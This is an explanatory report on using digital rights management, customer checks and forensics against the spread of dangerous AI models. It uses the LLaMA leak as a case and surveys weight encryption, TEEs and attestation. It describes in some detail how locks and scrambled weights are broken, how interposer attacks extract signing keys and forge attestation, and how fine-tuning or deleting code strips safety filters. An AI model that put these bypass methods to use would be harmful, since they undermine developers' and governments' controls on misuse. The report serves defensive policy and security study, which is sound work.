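# Digital rights management, customer checks and digital forensics as tools against AI proliferation

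## What is meant to be contained, and the three borrowed techniques

AI proliferation is the spread of a dangerous AI capability to people whom its developer did not choose or cannot hold to account. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed three techniques from other fields to slow it, and some are already in use. Digital rights management (DRM), which is used to protect films and software, would lock a model so that only licensed parties can run it. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which come from banking, establish who rents computing power or uses a model. Digital forensics, which investigators use to trace documents and photographs, traces an output, a copied model or a misuse campaign to its source.

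The leak of LLaMA in March 2023 is a useful first case because all three techniques were missing or incomplete. LLaMA was a set of four language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next word. Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced them on 24 February under a noncommercial licence. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), researchers had to apply for access, and the company decided case by case among academics, government and civil society staff, and industrial laboratories. A week later someone posted a link on the message board 4chan to a torrent, a download that users share directly with each other without a central server. Copies spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

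Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* conceded that some people had tried to get round the approval process, but defended the release strategy. The company also sent takedown requests, which were unlikely to succeed. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), recalled finding a working Meta download link among the torrent's files and publicising it. Meta disabled the link within two hours. Presser then spent about ninety minutes copying everything to a commercial storage service, and his announcement of the new source went viral.

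On 6 June, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asking what technical safeguards Meta had used, how it had vetted recipients, and what it had done to track the model's distribution. DRM, KYC and forensics are meant to address these concerns.

As released, the files ran on any suitable machine without a key or permission from Meta, so the company could not make the leaked copy useless. Meta did review applicants, but one wrong approval was enough for a leak, and by July Meta (2023) counted more than 100,000 requests for access. Presser thought the leaker could be found. He believed the download link in the torrent was the one Meta had generated for the leaker personally, so Meta needed only to look it up in its own list. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* went further and claimed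 that Meta had built in an identifier specifically to catch leakers, but offered no evidence. Neither account is based on a statement from Meta, and identifying the leaker would not have recovered the copies.

By June, the senators could point only to mild harm, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. They worried more about what spammers and criminals might do later with a model that nobody could withdraw. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all" because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it.

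### Weights, and four ways a capability spreads

The leak included LLaMA's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion of them. Anyone with a model's weights and the necessary hardware can run it without permission, and the hardware needed for LLaMA turned out to be modest. The smallest version at first needed close to 30 gigabytes of memory on a graphics processor. Within days, Analytics India Magazine reported, users had compressed the weights enough to run the model on a single gaming card, and one researcher had the smallest version producing several words a second on an ordinary desktop processor.

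The holder can also alter the model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples to teach it a task or change how it responds. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch, and it can also undo the developer's safety training.

Meta's rivals at the time kept their weights on their own servers and sold access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send requests and receive answers. The provider can then filter requests, keep records, fix faults and close accounts. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, argue that most restrictions on users may depend on this arrangement, since people with full access to a model can usually switch the restrictions off. They cite early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in which users could disable the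 safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

A developer can lose control of a capability if the model's weights are stolen or leaked, as LLaMA's were. The culprit may be an outside intruder, an employee, or an approved recipient. The developer can then pursue individual copies but cannot recall them all.

Developers also release weights on purpose. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. Meta allowed commercial use but asked downloaders for contact details and set conditions in its *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*. It argued that openness was safer because thousands of outside developers could test the models and find faults sooner. The two senators had partly accepted this argument the month before. They agreed that such research is harder on closed systems, but held that developers of centralised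 models could respond better to abuse, at least at that stage of the technology. Open release has real benefits, but it cannot be reversed, and a fault that outsiders find stays in every copy whose holder chooses not to fix it.

Distillation needs no copy of the weights. One model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher, until it reproduces much of what the teacher can do. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an association of AI developers with an obvious interest in the matter, uses the word "adversarial" only for outsiders who collect outputs covertly, often in breach of the terms of use. The student's quality depends partly on how many outputs they obtain and how much computing power they have for training. Outputs that include the intermediate reasoning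 a model writes before its answer are especially valuable, and providers of such models typically hide this reasoning from users.

The safety concern is that the copying is selective. Someone who wants a teacher's skill at programming collects examples of programming, and the student may learn little or nothing of the teacher's habit of refusing dangerous requests. The copying is also hard to spot because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, every collection method it describes has innocent uses too.

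Lastly, a person may misuse a model through their own account or someone else's. This transfers neither the weights nor the skill, and the provider can end the access once it notices the misuse. Until then, the user has the capability in practice. The senators' letter mentioned malware, phishing and financial fraud produced with ChatGPT, whose weights OpenAI had never released.

### The three techniques in their home fields

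DRM consists of technical measures that let someone use digital content only under the owner's conditions. For example, a film downloaded from a streaming service for a flight is encrypted and unreadable without a key. The player requests the key from the service, which checks the subscription and issues a key that expires after a set time. A copy of the file won't play on another machine. However, the film must eventually appear on a screen, where a camera can record it. Language models have a similar weakness, since a licensed user must receive the answers and can save them to train a student model. For AI, proposals range from weights that work properly only with a secret key to models that run only on particular chips.

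KYC is a duty or practice with four steps: identification, risk assessment, monitoring and reporting. Suppose a furniture importer opens a bank account. The bank asks for registration papers and the owners' passports, then rates the firm's risk by its trade and the countries it deals with. It monitors the payments and reports to the authorities any large cash deposits that a furniture business wouldn't explain. Most of the work falls in the last two steps, after the account is open. Meta approved LLaMA applicants case by case but had no real equivalent of those two steps once the files had left its servers.

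In AI, both model developers and companies that sell or rent out computing power can check their customers. Developers can, for instance, check users against lists of known scammers or the Entity List, a US government list of foreign parties subject to export restrictions. Anderljung and Hazell thought it likely in 2023 that many computing providers already checked their customers to comply with the Entity List.

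Forensic attribution means inferring from technical traces which model, copy or person produced something. Camera identification is one example. Slight differences among the light-sensitive points on a camera's sensor leave a faint pattern in every picture. An examiner who has the suspected camera can take test pictures, extract the pattern and measure how well it matches the photograph in question. The result is a degree of similarity, and its value as evidence depends on the false positive rate, the share of cameras that did not take the photograph but that the test would wrongly flag. Even a sound match identifies only the camera, so investigators need other evidence of who took the picture.

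The table gives the point at which each technique can act on each route, counted from the moment someone uses the capability.

| Route | DRM | KYC | Forensic attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or leak of weights | During use: the copy fails without a key or an approved chip | Before use: the developer vets anyone who receives a copy | After use: a planted fingerprint may identify the copy |
| Open release | None, since the weights are usable by design | Before use, if the developer sets conditions for downloading | After use, if there are licence terms to enforce |
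| Distillation | During use: the provider withholds the outputs that teach most | Before and during use: the provider checks accounts and watches for bulk collection | After use: the student may carry traces of its teacher |
| Misuse through an account | Little, since the user has valid access | Before and during use: the provider checks identity and monitors activity | After use: outputs and account records may lead to a person |

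Forensics is used after misuse has happened, but it has to be prepared beforehand. A provider that wants to recognise its model's text next year must put a watermark, a hidden statistical signal, into that text now, or keep a searchable store of outputs. Anderljung and Hazell count such steps among the measures that come before misuse, because they make a later response possible and may deter some people from trying. They also note that paraphrasing by another system can defeat a watermark, and that a store of everything users have generated raises privacy problems and sometimes produces false matches.

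None of the three techniques works on a model that its developer deliberately releases without conditions, because there is no key to withhold, no customer to check and no breach to trace. A cloud company might still notice a suspicious customer who rents chips to run or fine-tune such a model, but that only checks who rents the chips, and it misses anyone whose own computer is powerful enough.

These measures also restrict legitimate users, and a restriction may prevent more good use than bad. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They consider restrictions on capabilities justified where the possible harm is high, other measures are insufficient, and the restriction can be well targeted. LLaMA came close to the worst outcome of this tradeoff. The newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA* observed that bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers obeyed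 the licence. A Stanford team had fine-tuned LLaMA into an instruction-following model called Alpaca, and was withholding Alpaca's weights while the team talked to Meta.

The available measures also differ in maturity. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a study of options for governments, grades the technology for limiting proliferation. Controlled access for a limited set of users received the top grade, meaning no technological hurdles, as did policies against open release of high-risk models. Security for model weights needed significant further effort. Models that run only on specific hardware, the closest thing on the list to DRM, received the lowest grade, which is for ideas without a working prototype. The researchers call their grades preliminary, and the grades don't cover whether companies or governments would want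 to adopt a measure.

### Falling training costs

The four routes all begin with a model that somebody else has trained. A capability can also reach new people because they train a model of their own, and this becomes cheaper every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process with two functions. Money *i* spent on hardware buys a number of computing operations, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*). Those operations, given enough training data, produce a model of performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Together:

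*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Better chips raise *f*ₕ and better algorithms raise *f*ₐ, so each year the same money buys more performance and the same performance costs less. Pilz and colleagues call this fall in cost the access effect. It is the effect that matters for proliferation, because it lets more and more actors afford a given capability.

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing operations needed for that accuracy about every nine months. Together, these rates would cut the cost roughly 160-fold in four years, close to the ImageNet drop of at least 200-fold. There is less evidence for language models. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train in 2020, and two years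 later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. These figures stop in 2022, and the rate for image classifiers may not hold for other systems.

The largest developers benefit from the same improvements and have also increased their spending faster than everyone else. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of a few large investors and then spread. A ceiling on useful performance would let the followers catch up, as happened long ago with programs that read handwritten digits.

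Locking a leading model or checking its users does not stop an outsider who can afford to train an equally capable one. Checks on people who rent computing power can still reach that outsider, but these checks apply only above a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold, and they catch less as the amount needed for a given capability falls. Containment can lengthen the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability. Pilz and colleagues want developers and governments to use that time to evaluate the danger and build defences, for example by using the stronger models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt that this will work everywhere, because in biotechnology an attacker may keep the advantage even against a defender with a better model. For capabilities of that kind, they recommend that governments prepare ways to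 restrict the spread.

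## Encrypting and scrambling model weights

Anyone who downloaded the leaked LLaMA files could run them. A developer can make a stolen copy harder to use by encrypting the weights, or by altering them so that the model gives wrong answers to anyone without a secret key. Both methods need only software, so they are cheap and work on almost any computer. Their shared weakness is that the customer's machine needs the correct weights, or something equivalent to them, to produce correct answers.

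### Encrypted files and licence servers

A developer can distribute an encrypted model and have a licence server send the key to valid customers, as a streaming service does for a downloaded film. The customer's program then decrypts the weights into memory and runs the model.

Encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit to the customer. A thief who takes a backup disk gets an unreadable file, as long as the developer kept the key somewhere else. Encryption would have been less effective against the LLaMA leak. If the leaker was an approved recipient, as Presser believed, they would have had a valid licence and could have posted the decrypted weights.

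Irdeto, which has long protected television and video games from piracy, already sells similar protection for AI models. According to Irdeto's *AI model protection to enable digital rights management*, the product ties a model to particular processors and operating system versions, limits how long or how often a customer can use it, and stops a copied file from running elsewhere even after someone has reverse-engineered it. The document includes no test results to support these claims.

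The best early evidence on how well such locks work comes from mobile phones, because many apps carry small models that their makers want to keep secret. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran a model on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) stored the model unencrypted. The researchers then ran apps with encrypted models on a phone they controlled and searched its memory for the decrypted version. They reported succeeding with 66% of the protected apps. In a separate count, 18 distinct extracted models affected 347 apps, or 43% of all those with protected models, because developers often buy the same model from the same supplier.

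Some developers had encrypted their models several times, or had encrypted the program code as well. The extra encryption made no difference in the cases that Sun and colleagues describe, because the app had to undo every layer before it could use the model. The researchers deliberately used simple tools and regard their results as a lower bound on the problem.

Those models did jobs such as recognising faces and reading bank cards, and the study is now several years old. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a recent survey, still lists decryption at run time as the point where encrypted models on phones become exposed. It also describes theft as "far from trivial" in practice, since a developer may use a homemade encryption method or an unusual software framework that an attacker has to work out first.

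### Weights that need a secret

A developer can also leave the file readable and scramble the model inside it. For example, a small network might have four hidden units, A, B, C and D, in its first layer. Each unit computes a number from the input, and the second layer multiplies these numbers by fixed weights of 1, 4, −2 and 5, then adds up the results. For one input, the units might produce 3, 1, 2 and 0. To lock the network, the developer shuffles the first-layer units into the order C, A, D, B and leaves the second layer unchanged.

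| Second-layer weight | Original order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 3 | C = 2 |
| 4 | B = 1 | A = 3 |
| −2 | C = 2 | D = 0 |
| 5 | D = 0 | B = 1 |
| **Output** | 3 + 4 − 4 + 0 = **3** | 2 + 12 + 0 + 5 = **19** |

Every unit still computes what it did before, but the second layer now multiplies each result by the wrong weight. Anyone who knows the original order can put the units back and get 3 again. The order is therefore the key. (If the developer had shuffled the second layer in the same way, the output would have stayed at 3 and there would be no lock.)

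Four units have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, which a person could try by hand. A layer of 4,096 units has 4,096 × 4,095 × … × 1 possible orders, a number with 13,020 digits. The number of possible 256-bit keys, which are standard for strong encryption, has only 78 digits.

Nobody will guess a key like that, but the weights can still be exposed when an authorised user runs the model. The program must then either restore the order of the units or use the key to rearrange their results before the second layer receives them. If this happens in ordinary memory, the owner of the computer can copy the restored weights or the key, with the same effort whether there are 24 possible keys or 10^13,019.

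*Deep-Lock* (Alam and Mukhopadhyay, 2020) encrypts each weight separately, using keys derived from a single master key. Several other methods change only the most influential weights and keep the original values as the key. Fan and colleagues designed the "passport layer", a part of the network that works accurately only when the user supplies the right secret data, called a passport.

The key can also be used to scramble the model's inputs. Pyone, Maung and Kiya (2020) trained a classifier on pictures whose pixels they had shuffled within small blocks according to a key. It sorted pictures shuffled with the right key into ten categories with 94.70% accuracy, compared with 95.45% for an unprotected model. With the wrong key, accuracy fell to 25.84%. This method doesn't require unscrambling the weights, but the user's machine must hold the key to prepare each picture. An outsider with 2% of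 the training data could also recover about 20 percentage points of accuracy by retraining the model.

On an ordinary computer, scrambling adds little to plain encryption. It is more useful when the key can stay inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a chip designed to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. TEEs are often too small or too slow to run a whole language model. With scrambled weights, a fast but unprotected graphics processor can do the heavy multiplication, and the TEE corrects the results. The true weights never appear in ordinary memory, but an attacker may still be able to learn something about them from the scrambled ones.

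*LoREnc* (2026) describes a scheme that encrypts parts of a model and unlocks them for authorised users. It is designed to resist known extraction methods in practice, but does not claim to be cryptographically secure. The scheme assumes that a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects its keys, and it does not cover leaked keys or physical attacks on the hardware.

### What attackers recovered in tests

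An attacker who has a locked model but no key can try to repair the model by training it further. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, tested this on three older locks. They locked a large image classifier and then fine-tuned it for new tasks. This ordinary fine-tuning, which customers do routinely, repaired the damage. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of pictures in ten categories, the best fine-tuned model reached 93.4% accuracy without the key, compared with 94.27% for an authorised user.

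The ADALOC scheme selects the 5% of the network's neurons with the largest weights, stores those weights as the key and sets them to zero in the distributed model. Later authorised updates may change only the key, so the rest of the network continues to depend on it. Removing the key cut one image classifier's accuracy from 81.4% to 1.2% on a test with 100 categories, where guessing would score 1%.

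Wang and colleagues then gave an attacker the locked model and up to 20% of the training data. The highest accuracy the attacker recovered was 28.3%, on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, where authorised users got 92.6%. This is a much better result than the older locks achieved. However, a fifth of Fashion-MNIST is 12,000 labelled pictures, so an attacker could do far better by ignoring the locked model and training a new classifier from scratch. The 28.3% measures only how poor a starting point the locked model is.

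The experiments also covered only models that classify pictures or text. Wang and colleagues warn that the important weights may be more widely spread in generative models, such as chatbots, so a small key might be less reliable. They did not test an attacker who exploits knowledge of how the scheme chooses its key.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, used a more informative comparison. They studied schemes that keep the key in a TEE and send scrambled weights to an unprotected processor. Adding random noise to every weight would hide the weights well, but removing the effect of the noise from each result would take the TEE as much work as doing the original multiplication itself. To reduce that work, designers instead reorder or rescale the columns of a weight table, change a small fraction of its entries,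 or add a mask with a simple mathematical structure.

Scrambling methods that need little computation leave recognisable patterns in the weights. Companies often make their private model by fine-tuning a public one, and the two remain similar, so an attacker can compare the scrambled model with the public one and work out the scrambling piece by piece, without trying whole keys. Many schemes also change the key regularly to limit what an attacker can learn about any one key. In this attack, the changes helped the attacker by providing several scrambled versions of the same weights to compare.

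Zhou and colleagues tested their attack on four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, giving the attacker at most 1% of the task's training data. They compared the results with a baseline, in which the attacker ignores the scrambled weights and fine-tunes the public model on the same data, and a ceiling, in which the attacker receives the private model unscrambled. On average, the attack produced copies 1.45 times as accurate as the baseline, compared with 1.46 times for the ceiling, so the scrambling protected almost nothing.

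*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reports a separate attack on ArrowCloak, one of the stronger schemes in that group. The attack recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the hidden column order in six combinations of model and task, without training data or queries to the protected model. A layer with 768 columns, the width of the smallest language model that Zhou and colleagues tested, has about 10^1,884 possible orders.

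Zhou and colleagues also propose stronger disguises that mix both the columns and the rows of the weight table. On average, these brought the attacker's results back down to the baseline. But the team tested the new disguises only against their existing attack, and they don't claim universal security. An attacker who knows about the new disguises may do better.

The attack depends on a public model related to the private one. If a developer trains its own base model and never releases it, the attacker has no such model to work from, and the tests do not show how well scrambling would protect the weights in that case. Most of the largest AI developers are in this position, but when a company adapts an open-weight model for use on phones, the attacker can use the public original.

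### OML and permission for every answer

Researchers developed these schemes separately, each with its own definition of security. *OML* (Cheng, Contente et al., 2024) tries to define the goal in general terms. OML stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal", meaning that anyone could download the model and run it on their own machine, the owner could charge for each use, and the model would work properly only under the owner's rules. "Open" has a narrower sense here than in "open-weight", because users could run the model like a commercial program, without being able to read how it works inside.

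The procedure begins when a user has an input *x*, such as a question. The user's program computes *h(x)*, a short code that depends on the input, and sends it to the owner. If the owner agrees, it uses a secret key *k* to produce a permission *p* = σ(*h(x)*, *k*), which is valid for that input alone. The user then runs the locked model on *x* and *p* together. Writing *M* for the original model, *M*′ for the locked one and *d* for the difference between two outputs, Cheng and colleagues require that:

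- with a valid permission, *d*(*M*′(*x*, *p*), *M*(*x*)) ≤ ε₁, so that authorised answers are almost as good as the original's
- with an invalid permission, *d*(*M*′(*x*, *p*), *M*(*x*)) > ε₂, where ε₂ is larger than ε₁, so that unauthorised answers are clearly worse
- the locked model takes at most (1 + ε₃) times as long to run

The lock must also withstand an attacker who can inspect every weight and has already received several authorised answers. Such an attacker should be unable to build a copy that works without permission or to forge permission for a new input.

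This design is better suited to collecting payment than to ensuring safety. If *h(x)* is a code that conceals the question, the owner can refuse a customer but cannot recognise a dangerous request. To screen requests, the owner would have to see them, and the user would lose privacy, which is a main reason for running a model locally.

If the permission check is just an instruction to run the model only when the permission is valid, an attacker with the file would find that instruction and delete it. The check has to be built into the model's calculations so that removing it ruins the model. Cheng and colleagues compare five ways of doing this or making up for its absence.

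| Construction | How it works | What it assumes | Added running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software obfuscation | Tangles the check into the program and the network | Attackers will not put in the effort to untangle it | Negligible |
| Trusted hardware | Decrypts and runs the model inside a TEE after checking the permission | The chip maker's protection holds | Moderate |
| Encrypted computation | Runs the model on encrypted numbers, and the owner decrypts the answer | Certain mathematical problems are hard to solve | Very high |
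| Melange | Protects a small core by hardware or encryption and obfuscates the rest | The assumptions behind each part | Depends on the size of the core |
| OML 1.0 | Plants fingerprints that expose unlicensed use afterwards | Operators fear the financial penalty | Close to zero |

Only the first four try to stop unauthorised use in advance. OML 1.0, which Cheng and colleagues built and tested, catches it later.

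Ordinary obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to follow, by renaming parts, adding useless steps and breaking up the order of instructions. Cheng and colleagues expect it to deter casual attackers and slow skilled ones, but think a dedicated team will eventually get through.

Cryptographers study a much stronger version called indistinguishability obfuscation. It takes two programs of similar size that do exactly the same thing and disguises them so well that no feasible analysis can tell which was which. Cheng and colleagues argue that a secure OML lock would be possible if this were available for AI models, together with unforgeable signatures. Their argument that nobody could cut out the permission check is closer to a sketch than a full proof. They present the lock as a theoretical possibility, since existing methods of this kind are far too slow.

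Fully homomorphic encryption allows a computer to add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A user could run a model whose weights stay encrypted throughout, and only the owner could decrypt the answer. This would avoid the weakness of licence servers, because the unencrypted weights would never be in the user's memory. Cheng and colleagues put the slowdown at 1,000 to 100,000 times, which makes the method infeasible for full-scale language models. An answer that normally takes one second would take 17 minutes to 28 hours. Some versions also need the weights rounded to whole numbers, which can make the model less accurate. The owner would also have to stay online to decrypt every answer, and could read them all.

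The Melange design tries to limit overhead by strongly protecting only a core part of the model and obfuscating the rest. An attacker who gets through the obfuscation still lacks the core, and would have to pay for many authorised answers to train a replacement. The owner can make this more expensive by charging more per answer or enlarging the core, but honest customers then also pay more or wait longer.

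Even perfect encryption would leave this last route open. Cheng and colleagues prove that no lock can hold against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, because the attacker can learn the model's behaviour from the answers alone. They also estimate how many answers, *N*, are enough under idealised conditions:

*N* ≥ *C* × (*D* + log(1/δ)) / ε²

*D* measures how complex the model is, ε is the average error the attacker will accept, δ is the chance that the copying fails, and *C* is a constant. Halving the acceptable error quadruples the number of answers needed. An owner therefore has to limit how many answers each customer gets, however well the weights are protected. The formula gives a number of answers that is enough for copying to work, but a smaller number may also be enough.

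### Break once, copy everywhere

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Protection* (2002), by Peter Biddle, Paul England, Marcus Peinado and Bryan Willman of Microsoft, made the general case against locks of this kind before any of these schemes existed. It used "darknet" to mean all the networks and habits by which people share digital files without permission. The argument starts from three assumptions: some users will always manage to get a widely distributed work into a form they can copy, people will copy a work they want if they can, and fast connections link those people.

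If all three hold, a lock has to withstand the most skilled user in the world, because everyone else can download that person's unlocked copy. Making the lock ten times harder to break may reduce the number of people who can break it from a thousand to ten, but this barely helps the owner.

DVDs used an encryption method called the Content Scramble System, and each licensed player contained a secret key for reading the discs. In 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and others released DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. It relied on a key taken from a software player whose maker had hidden it badly. The film industry could stop supporting that key on new discs, but it could not change the millions already sold. The keys were also only 40 bits long, and cryptographers soon found ways to break the encryption without a stolen key. Longer keys would have fixed that weakness,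 but people could still have extracted keys from players, since every player had to contain one that worked.

Protection that can be broken can still be useful. Studios went on selling DVDs for years after DeCSS broke their encryption, since most customers found it easier to buy or rent a disc than to look for a pirated copy. The obstacles that Huang and colleagues describe on phones similarly make theft slow and laborious. Protection that lasts a year also gives developers and governments more time to prepare before the capability spreads anyway as training gets cheaper.

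The commercial argument applies only partly to dangerous capabilities. A studio does well if nineteen out of twenty viewers pay, but a developer worried about cyberattacks is concerned with the few people who would still copy the model. They may have more skill and money than the others, and they are the least likely to give up because copying is inconvenient.

Unlike films, which any laptop can play, the largest AI models need expensive hardware, so fewer people can use a stolen copy even after someone has unlocked it. This protection weakens as users find ways to shrink the model, which took them only days with LLaMA.

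## Tying a model to trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to remove the main weakness of software locks by decrypting the weights inside a protected area of the chip that the customer can't access. The processor encrypts any data it sends from this area to ordinary memory, and the key stays inside the chip. Anyone who searched that memory for decrypted weights, as Sun and colleagues did on phones, should find only encrypted data.

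The developer also needs some assurance about an unfamiliar machine before sending it a key. The chip provides this through attestation, a signed statement that identifies the hardware and the software running on it.

### How the key reaches the chip

Suppose a developer wants a cloud company to run its model without giving the company a usable copy. The developer delivers the weights encrypted and keeps the key, which it releases in this sequence:

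1. The chip measures the software. As the protected area starts up, the chip computes a hash *m* of the program in it, a short code that would come out differently if anyone had changed a single character.
2. The chip signs the measurement. The developer sends a random number *n*, and the program creates a new pair of keys: a private one that stays in the protected area and a public one, *pk*. The chip signs *m*, *n* and *pk* together, using a signing key that its manufacturer has certified.
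3. The developer checks the result. The signature must lead back to the manufacturer's certificate, *m* must match a program the developer has approved, and *n* must be the number it has just sent, which rules out an old statement.
4. The developer encrypts the model's key with *pk* and sends it. Only the matching private key can open it.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model there. The answers leave, but the weights don't.

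| Step | Whom the developer has to trust | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | The manufacturer, for the chip's design and built-in software | An altered program passes as the approved one |
| Signing | The manufacturer, for keeping each chip's signing key secret | An attacker signs statements for machines with no protection |
| Checking | Its own staff, for approving a program that doesn't leak | The approved program gives the weights away |
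| Releasing | Its own key server | A thief takes the key at the source |
| Decrypting | The manufacturer, for isolating the protected area | The machine's operator reads the weights |

The appeal of this arrangement is that the cloud company is missing from the table. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a TEE as separating who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls the data. Here the cloud company runs the chip, a firm such as Intel secures it, and the developer controls the weights.

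### Processors, GPUs and the cost in speed

Intel makes two versions of the trusted execution environment (TEE). SGX protects part of a single program, while TDX protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the physical one with others. AMD's SEV-SNP also protects virtual machines. Large language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), so a TEE on the main processor is not enough for them. Nvidia added a confidential mode to its H100 GPU, which shipped in 2023 according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. The GPU produces its own attestation, and the GPU and main processor encrypt the data that passes between them. The developer must check both attestations and confirm that the two chips belong to the same machine.

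The protection slows a model only slightly, and far less than fully homomorphic encryption does. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests of Meta's Llama 2 in three sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, inside TDX and SGX. Throughput, the amount of text produced per second, fell by less than 10%, and latency, the delay a user notices, rose by less than 20%. On H100 GPUs, throughput fell by 4–8%. At those rates, a company that needs the output of 100 unprotected GPUs would have to run 105 to 109 protected ones.

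The loss on the H100 shrank when the GPU handled more requests at once or longer inputs, because it then did more calculation per encrypted transfer. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the H200, the H100's successor. Intel and AMD have developed faster protected connections between processor and GPU, called TDX Connect and SEV-IO, but Nvidia did not yet support them.

A single percentage can mislead, though. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and found both a delay that users would notice and a steady loss of throughput. It recommends measuring each model separately before deciding how many machines to buy. The benchmark used one GPU, but the largest models run on many at once. Traffic between those GPUs would also need protection, so the published figures may understate the slowdown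 for the largest models.

Cloud companies already offer this hardware. By 2024 Microsoft, Google and Amazon were promoting confidential computing for AI, according to Unmitigated Risk, and in May 2025 Google announced confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs for training and running models. Meta uses trusted execution environments (TEEs) in Private Processing, which runs WhatsApp's AI features on Meta's servers.

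Most of these services exist to keep a customer's data from the company that runs the computer. WhatsApp users, for instance, want to keep their messages from Meta. An AI developer can use the same hardware to protect its own model weights instead of a customer's data. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a set of recommendations from the American research organisation RAND, includes hardware-based encryption of model weights, but only for weights in storage. It also advises developers to keep weights on secure servers and off local devices.

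### Physical attacks since 2025

Early versions of SGX, built for personal computers, protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. Server versions protect up to a terabyte, but Intel gave up some safeguards to make that practical. On current servers, the same data at the same place in memory always encrypts to the same result, so someone watching the memory traffic can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. The processor also can't detect when an encrypted value has been replaced with an older one.

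Four attacks have exploited such gaps with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. The table's details on Battering RAM come from KU Leuven, and those on WireTap come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The details on the other two attacks come from the papers named after them, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). DDR5 memory modules are a generation newer than DDR4.

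| Attack | Attacker's access | Equipment | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025), DDR4 | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Protected data on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap (2025), DDR4 | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | An Intel SGX signing key, within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail (2025), DDR5 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Signing keys from fully updated Intel machines, and secret keys inside AMD's protected virtual machines |
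| DDRop (2026), DDR5 | One brief visit and control of the host's software | $159 in parts | Forged Intel attestation and, in Intel's default mode, the memory of other customers' virtual machines |

Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. The prices leave out expertise, and the $159 for DDRop, for example, excludes research, development and assembly. However, De Meulemeester and colleagues have published their board designs and software, so later attackers would not have to repeat most of that work.

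Losing a signing key is worse for a developer than losing the contents of one machine. An attacker with the key can sign a statement vouching for any computer, including one without any protection. The developer's check would succeed, and the developer would send the model's key to a machine that decrypts the weights into ordinary memory. Extracting the key from one chip could therefore unlock a model for everyone, as extracting one player's key did for DVDs.

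Chuang and colleagues came close to showing this in practice. They ran a language model service on dstack, Phala's confidential computing tool, and it passed Nvidia's attestation although the work was running outside any TEE. They could present the attestation of a GPU in another computer as their own. There was no reliable link between the GPU and the processor that attested to the rest of the machine, so the attack did not require breaking Nvidia's protection.

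DDRop falsifies the measurement without compromising the signing key. The attacker starts an altered program and replaces its recorded hash with that of an approved one, and the chip then signs the false value. The attack also works in TDX's optional, stronger cryptographic integrity mode, although that mode does protect other customers' virtual machines. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers call it the first interposer attack to alter protected data on an up-to-date TDX system, rather than only read it. The effect on AMD's chips is more limited.

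Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights through patterns in encrypted memory. AMD's newer server processors hide the encrypted memory from the host's software to prevent this, but Chuang and colleagues could still see the traffic on the wires.

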